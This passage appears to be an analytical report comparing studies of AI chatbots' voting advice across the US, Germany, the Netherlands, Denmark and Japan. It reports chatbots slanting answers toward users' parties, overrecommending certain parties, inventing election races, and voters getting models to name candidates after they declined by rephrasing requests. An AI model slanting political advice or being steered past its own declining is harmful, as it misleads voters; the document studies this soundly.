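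The Princeton team's formula measures how much the personalised answers differ, not how far they are from neutral, though the team describes them as more slanted. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs received an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so memory moved the answer towards the user's party and made it neutral. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy received an answer rated 0 without memory and one rated −3 with it, which recommended voting for the Democrat. The average effect could come from slight shifts in most answers or from a few shifts as large as this one.

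The slant seems to come from what answers emphasise, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quotes their finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

These results are preliminary, and one of the two judges comes from the company that makes ChatGPT. If the judges share a mistaken idea of the political centre, the error should largely cancel out when they compare answers to the same question, but it would distort any estimate of ChatGPT's overall lean. The low rate of recommendations applies only to questions that political scientists chose. ChatGPT answered each question once, and nobody pressed it for a name after it declined.

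### How voters obtain a recommendation

A New York Times report from July 2026, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *‘Who should I vote for?’*, describes several voters who pressed chatbots to recommend a candidate. Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles County, sent Claude a photograph of her ballot and asked whom to vote for. When Claude declined, she asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options, because she wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor. Claude then advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over City Council member Nithya Raman.

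In Atlanta, Chris Johnson asked ChatGPT which candidate in the state primary was the most libertarian. ChatGPT resisted at first, but when he told it to rely on voting records, it suggested Brad Raffensperger, a Republican candidate for governor.

Both voters had supplied a criterion, so the chatbot could name a candidate without expressing a preference of its own. Claude answered a question about tactics, and ChatGPT answered one about the candidates' records. Neither answer is good evidence of how the model would vote. A reporter chose these voters for a story about using AI, so their experiences show that rephrasing the question can get a chatbot to name a candidate, but not how often it does.

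The AI Voting Advice Project's *LLM Voting Advice for Politically Aligned Users* tests how much the criterion matters. The project gave twelve models six short self-descriptions from voters, each followed by a question about whether to vote for a Democrat or a Republican. It asked every question in both party orders, ten times each, at a temperature of 0. The prompt let the models answer "Democrat", "Republican" or "I cannot assist you".

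| Voter's self-description | Declined, Democratic version | Declined, Republican version |
|---|---|---|
| Socially and economically liberal or conservative | 5.8% | 11.2% |
| Typically, but not always, agrees with the party | 56.2% | 63.7% |
| Agrees with the party but dislikes its methods | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The models recommended a party much more often when the match was more obvious. All 700 recommendations named the party that the voter had described as closer. The project calls this 100% accuracy, but 69 of the recommendations went to voters who disliked their party's methods, and the project had expected the models to decline in those cases.

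Grok 4.1 Fast declined to name a candidate only 6.7% of the time, compared with 65.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 66.7% for GPT-5.2 and 91.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. Grok recommended Democrats in 45.0% of its answers and Republicans in 48.3%, close to the even split of the voters it was advising.

Later versions of Grok don't always name a candidate so readily. In Convovo's test, Grok 4.7 refused slightly more often than GPT-6.1 Sol. The hidden text added to each Grok request, about 1,240 tokens according to 林, may have affected whether Grok gave a name and which one it gave.

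Gemini 3 Flash's willingness to tell voters whom to choose depends on the task. It declined 110 of the project's 120 questions, but recommended parties to thousands of German voters when Atkinson and Saproza asked it to. The project's American prompt listed declining as an acceptable answer, while the German task was to add a column of party names to a data file. The country and the information about the voters also differed, so the option to decline may explain only part of the difference.

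Atkinson and Saproza write that the models they tried usually recommended a party when pressed directly. They contrast this with OpenAI's 2024 statement that it had instructed ChatGPT to "not express political preferences or recommend candidates even when asked explicitly".

### Which parties the advice favours

Once a chatbot recommends parties, a researcher needs a benchmark to tell a political slant from good matching. Atkinson and Saproza used a rule like the ones in conventional voting advice applications. For each party j, they calculated

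congruence = −Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here x is the voter's position on an issue and z is the party's, both on a scale from 1 to 11, and w is the importance the voter gives the issue, from 1 to 5. Perfect agreement gives a score of zero, and each disagreement lowers it. The party positions came from a 2024 survey of experts on each country's politics.

This rule matched 19% of the voters with the far-right AfD, while Gemini recommended the party to 29%, about 1.5 times as many. The rule matched 5% with the far-left Die Linke, compared with about 2% for Gemini. The rule uses the same three issues that Gemini received, so it is a much fairer benchmark than actual votes, and it still shows Gemini overrecommending the AfD.

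Most of the additional AfD recommendations went to people whom the rule had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. On the left, most of the voters that Die Linke lost went to the Social Democrats. Gemini therefore usually chose a different party on the same side as the rule's choice.

Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini may place the CDU/CSU at a more moderate position on immigration than the experts do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voter is at 9 on restricting immigration, the CDU/CSU is at 8 and the AfD is at 11. The CDU/CSU is closer to the voter, but if a model wrongly places it at 6, the AfD becomes closer and the model recommends the AfD even without a bias toward that party. Another possibility is that the AfD's heavy press coverage makes its name more prominent in the training data.

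Despite this skew, Gemini's advice matched the rule in just under 70% of cases. If the voters had followed it, just over half would have been closer to their party on the three issues, and about 12% would have been further away. The predicted gain was 43% larger for the people least interested in politics than for those most interested.

It is also unclear whether Gemini had access to people's votes. Atkinson and Saproza state that it received only their views and priorities, but they list the chosen party among the columns they kept before uploading the files. Access to that column could have made Gemini's advice match the actual votes more closely. It would hardly explain the extra AfD recommendations, since fewer than 15% of the voters had chosen the AfD.

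The Dutch data protection authority found a different kind of distortion in October 2025, shortly before a general election. It gave four chatbots voter profiles based on the country's established voting advice applications. In 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA. Some parties, including the centrist Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even for voters who matched them. The advice favoured one prominent party on each side, so it might have looked balanced to a researcher who counted only left and right.

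Danish researchers also found that chatbots favour particular parties. They created fictional voters from political candidates' answers to an election questionnaire and asked several models to recommend parties for them, according to *Researchers* (2026), a University of Copenhagen press release. The models recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never ranked the Conservatives, the liberal party Venstre or the right-wing Denmark Democrats first.

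When the Danish team had the models answer policy questions themselves, their answers fell in the centre or to the left of it, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative. Neither party is among the three that the press release names as overrecommended. A model's own answers may therefore be a poor predictor of which parties it recommends. The researchers point out that most chatbots learn mainly from English-language text, so some of the uneven advice could come from poor knowledge of Danish politics.

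### A conservative default and a Communist recommendation

In Japan, the advice changed direction depending on whether the voter mentioned an issue. During the 2026 lower house election, Miyazaki and Hall used 36,300 invented voter profiles to ask chatbots which of 11 parties to support in the proportional vote, where people choose a party instead of a person. Each profile gave the voter's gender, region and type of area, and most also stated a position on one of 12 policy issues.

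The table shows how often the models recommended the governing conservative LDP and the Japanese Communist Party when the profile contained no policy position. The percentages are of all responses, including refusals.

| Model and search tools | LDP | Communist Party |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 47.7% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, web | 49.8% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, web and X | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 4.6% | 7.3% |
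| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 1.3% |

Three of the five chatbots defaulted to the LDP, though two of those are the same Grok model with different search tools. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini often refused to answer, so their percentages are low for every party. About 16% of the recommendations GPT-5 Mini did make were for the Communists and 10% were for the LDP, but these percentages represent a few dozen answers at most.

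A single stated position could change a chatbot's advice almost completely. If a voter supported amending the constitution, the chance of an LDP recommendation rose by 50 to 68 percentage points. If the voter opposed it, the chance of a Communist recommendation rose by 37 to 98 points, with the largest rise in Grok when it could search both the web and X. Grok, which gave the most conservative advice to voters who mentioned no issue, recommended the Communists most often to opponents of the amendment.

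Recommending a left-wing party to a voter with left-wing views is reasonable, but the models converged on the Communists even though Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democratic Party held equally left-wing positions on the amendment and on nuclear power. Miyazaki and Hall found the same pattern in March 2026, after the election, when they tested four newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6).

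Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the sources models can access. The Communist Party keeps its website and newspaper open, while major Japanese news organisations block AI companies' web crawlers. Models also often classified the party newspaper as independent journalism. Party websites were the most common type of source in 42.2% of GPT-5 Mini's answers.

That explanation fits Grok less well. Grok mostly cited national newspapers, yet it responded most strongly to left-wing positions. The Communist site was still among the three sites it cited most, and a single page may influence an answer more than several newspaper articles. Miyazaki and Hall caution that the citations do not explain the differences between models. Repeating the questions with the party's website blocked would test the explanation better.

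Letting Grok search X as well as the web had little effect on its overall advice. The LDP lost 1.4 points and the Communists 1.0, while Reiwa gained 1.9. This was a modest shift to the left, although many Americans consider X right-wing.

### Four chatbots and the American midterms

The American evidence doesn't point to one side either. Voting Monitor's website *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* questioned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok every day and had collected 274,931 answers by November 1, 2026. In a typical question, an undecided voter names an issue and a position on it and asks which candidate's record and policies fit best. The chatbot chooses from a randomly ordered list. When the four chatbots received the same question, they disagreed about the candidate 42% of the time.

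The table compares the average leads in the polls with the leads in the chatbots' answers over 30 days.

| Senate race | Lead in polls | Lead in chatbots' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Mary Peltola (Democrat), 1.2 points | Dan Sullivan (Republican), 12 points |
| Iowa | Ashley Hinson (Republican), 1.0 | Ashley Hinson, 11 |
| Maine | Troy Jackson (Democrat), 0.7 | Susan Collins (Republican), 12 |
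| Michigan | Abdul El-Sayed (Democrat), 1.8 | Abdul El-Sayed, 4.6 |
| Ohio | Sherrod Brown (Democrat), 4.6 | Sherrod Brown, 23 |

In every race except Michigan's, the chatbots favoured the candidate with the longer career in Congress. A question about candidates' records could easily produce this pattern, because a longer career leaves more votes and statements to cite. Five races are too few to establish that career length matters, but it explains the mix of Republican and Democratic leads better than a partisan lean does.

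The gap between the chatbots and the polls is a weak measure of bias. When a voter wants to limit oil drilling in Alaska, that position nearly determines which candidate fits. The chatbots' overall margin therefore depends on which issues the site asks about and how often the imagined voter takes each side. The site's polling figures for the Alaska governor's race also conflict. Its chart shows the Republican Bernadette Wilson ahead by 2.4 points, while its daily summary shows the Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins ahead by almost 20.

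Chatbots can also make mistakes before they start matching voters to candidates. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post had six chatbots prepare guides for addresses in every American county. In 48% of the more than 3,000 guides, the chatbots failed to say which congressional district the address was in. ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Many errors came from inaccurate websites that seemed to be made with AI. Such mistakes do not necessarily favour a party overall, but a chatbot cannot recommend a candidate it has left out.

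### What developers count as neutral

Developers treat some refusals as a form of bias. OpenAI's 2025 bias test uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from neutral to emotionally charged. A language model scores the answers for five faults: giving personal opinions, refusing without justification, covering one side more fully, dismissing the user's view and amplifying the user's view. Unlike declining to vote, declining to explain the candidates' tax plans would usually count as an unjustified refusal.

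OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That percentage covers all kinds of conversations, most of them unrelated to politics, so it is a poor measure of the risk for a voter who asks about an election. OpenAI's test also leaves out web search, which may have contributed to the Communist recommendations in Japan.

Anthropic tests models on 1,350 pairs of matched requests. A model that refused both requests in a pair would treat the two sides alike, so Anthropic reports refusals separately and regards a high rate as a fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs and refused 3% of requests, while Meta's Llama 4 was even-handed in 66% and refused 9%. The New York Times report quotes Anthropic's aim of giving users "comprehensive, accurate and balanced responses" that help them reach their own conclusions. For both companies, a good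 answer to a voter would explain the options without endorsing one.

Vetto, a company that evaluates AI models, applies a stricter standard in its benchmark for Brazil's 2026 election. When a user demands a choice between Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Flávio Bolsonaro, the model should decline to endorse either and also point out that the choice is a false dichotomy. A researcher who counts only votes on a two-candidate ballot would discard such an answer.

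The American government has begun to set its own standards. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order that bars federal agencies from buying AI models that fail a test of "ideological neutrality". On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which companies may be deceiving consumers if they steer chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives". The public could comment until July 31, and no final version was known as of early December. An opinion piece in The New Republic (2026) objects that the administration would decide what counts as ideological, and that companies may comply with a vague standard even if it would fail in court.

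### Slant without a vote

A chatbot can decline every candidate ballot and still help one side more than the other. Gemini 3 Flash made ten recommendations to American voters, all for Democrats. The AI Voting Advice Project counts them as correct because each went to a voter on the Democratic side, but no conservative received a recommendation. This gap may be due to the wording of one prompt, since the project ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 0 and all ten recommendations could have come from the same one.

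Other models differed in which party they recommended more often. Mistral Large 3 recommended Democrats in 30.8% of its answers and Republicans in 16.7%, while Qwen 3 14B recommended Democrats in 31.7% and Republicans in 39.2%. The voters were evenly split between the two sides, so each model advised one side more readily than the other.

Suppose 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives ask a chatbot whom to vote for, and it recommends a candidate to 20% of the liberals and 10% of the conservatives. Even if every recommendation matches the user's politics, the chatbot will recommend the Democrat 200 times and the Republican 100 times. If the chatbot always refuses to choose when the prompt doesn't describe a voter, a test using only such prompts would not detect this difference.

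A chatbot can also influence voters through its answers about issues. The Washington Post asked the models behind several chatbots political questions. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions*, OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers 80% of the time, while Gemini presented both left- and right-wing arguments in more than 90% of its answers. The Post tested short answers, which leave less room for opposing arguments than an ordinary conversation, so 80% may overstate how one-sided ChatGPT usually is. Even so, the result contrasts sharply with the Princeton audit, in which OpenAI's chatbot almost never endorsed a candidate.

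The New Republic cites a 2025 study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated chatbots' answers to political questions. Even Democrats perceived nearly every major model as leaning left, and models from xAI, Grok's developer, ranked second furthest left among the eight companies tested. A year later, Grok recommended mostly Republicans in Convovo's forced test. The two tests used different versions of Grok, so its leaning may have changed, but a model could also lean one way when it writes about issues and another when it chooses candidates.

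In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's answer to the Ohio voter with memory off was rated −1.5, halfway between neutral and the strongest Democratic slant. ChatGPT made both of its outright recommendations with memory on, so this answer favoured the Democratic side without telling the voter whom to choose.
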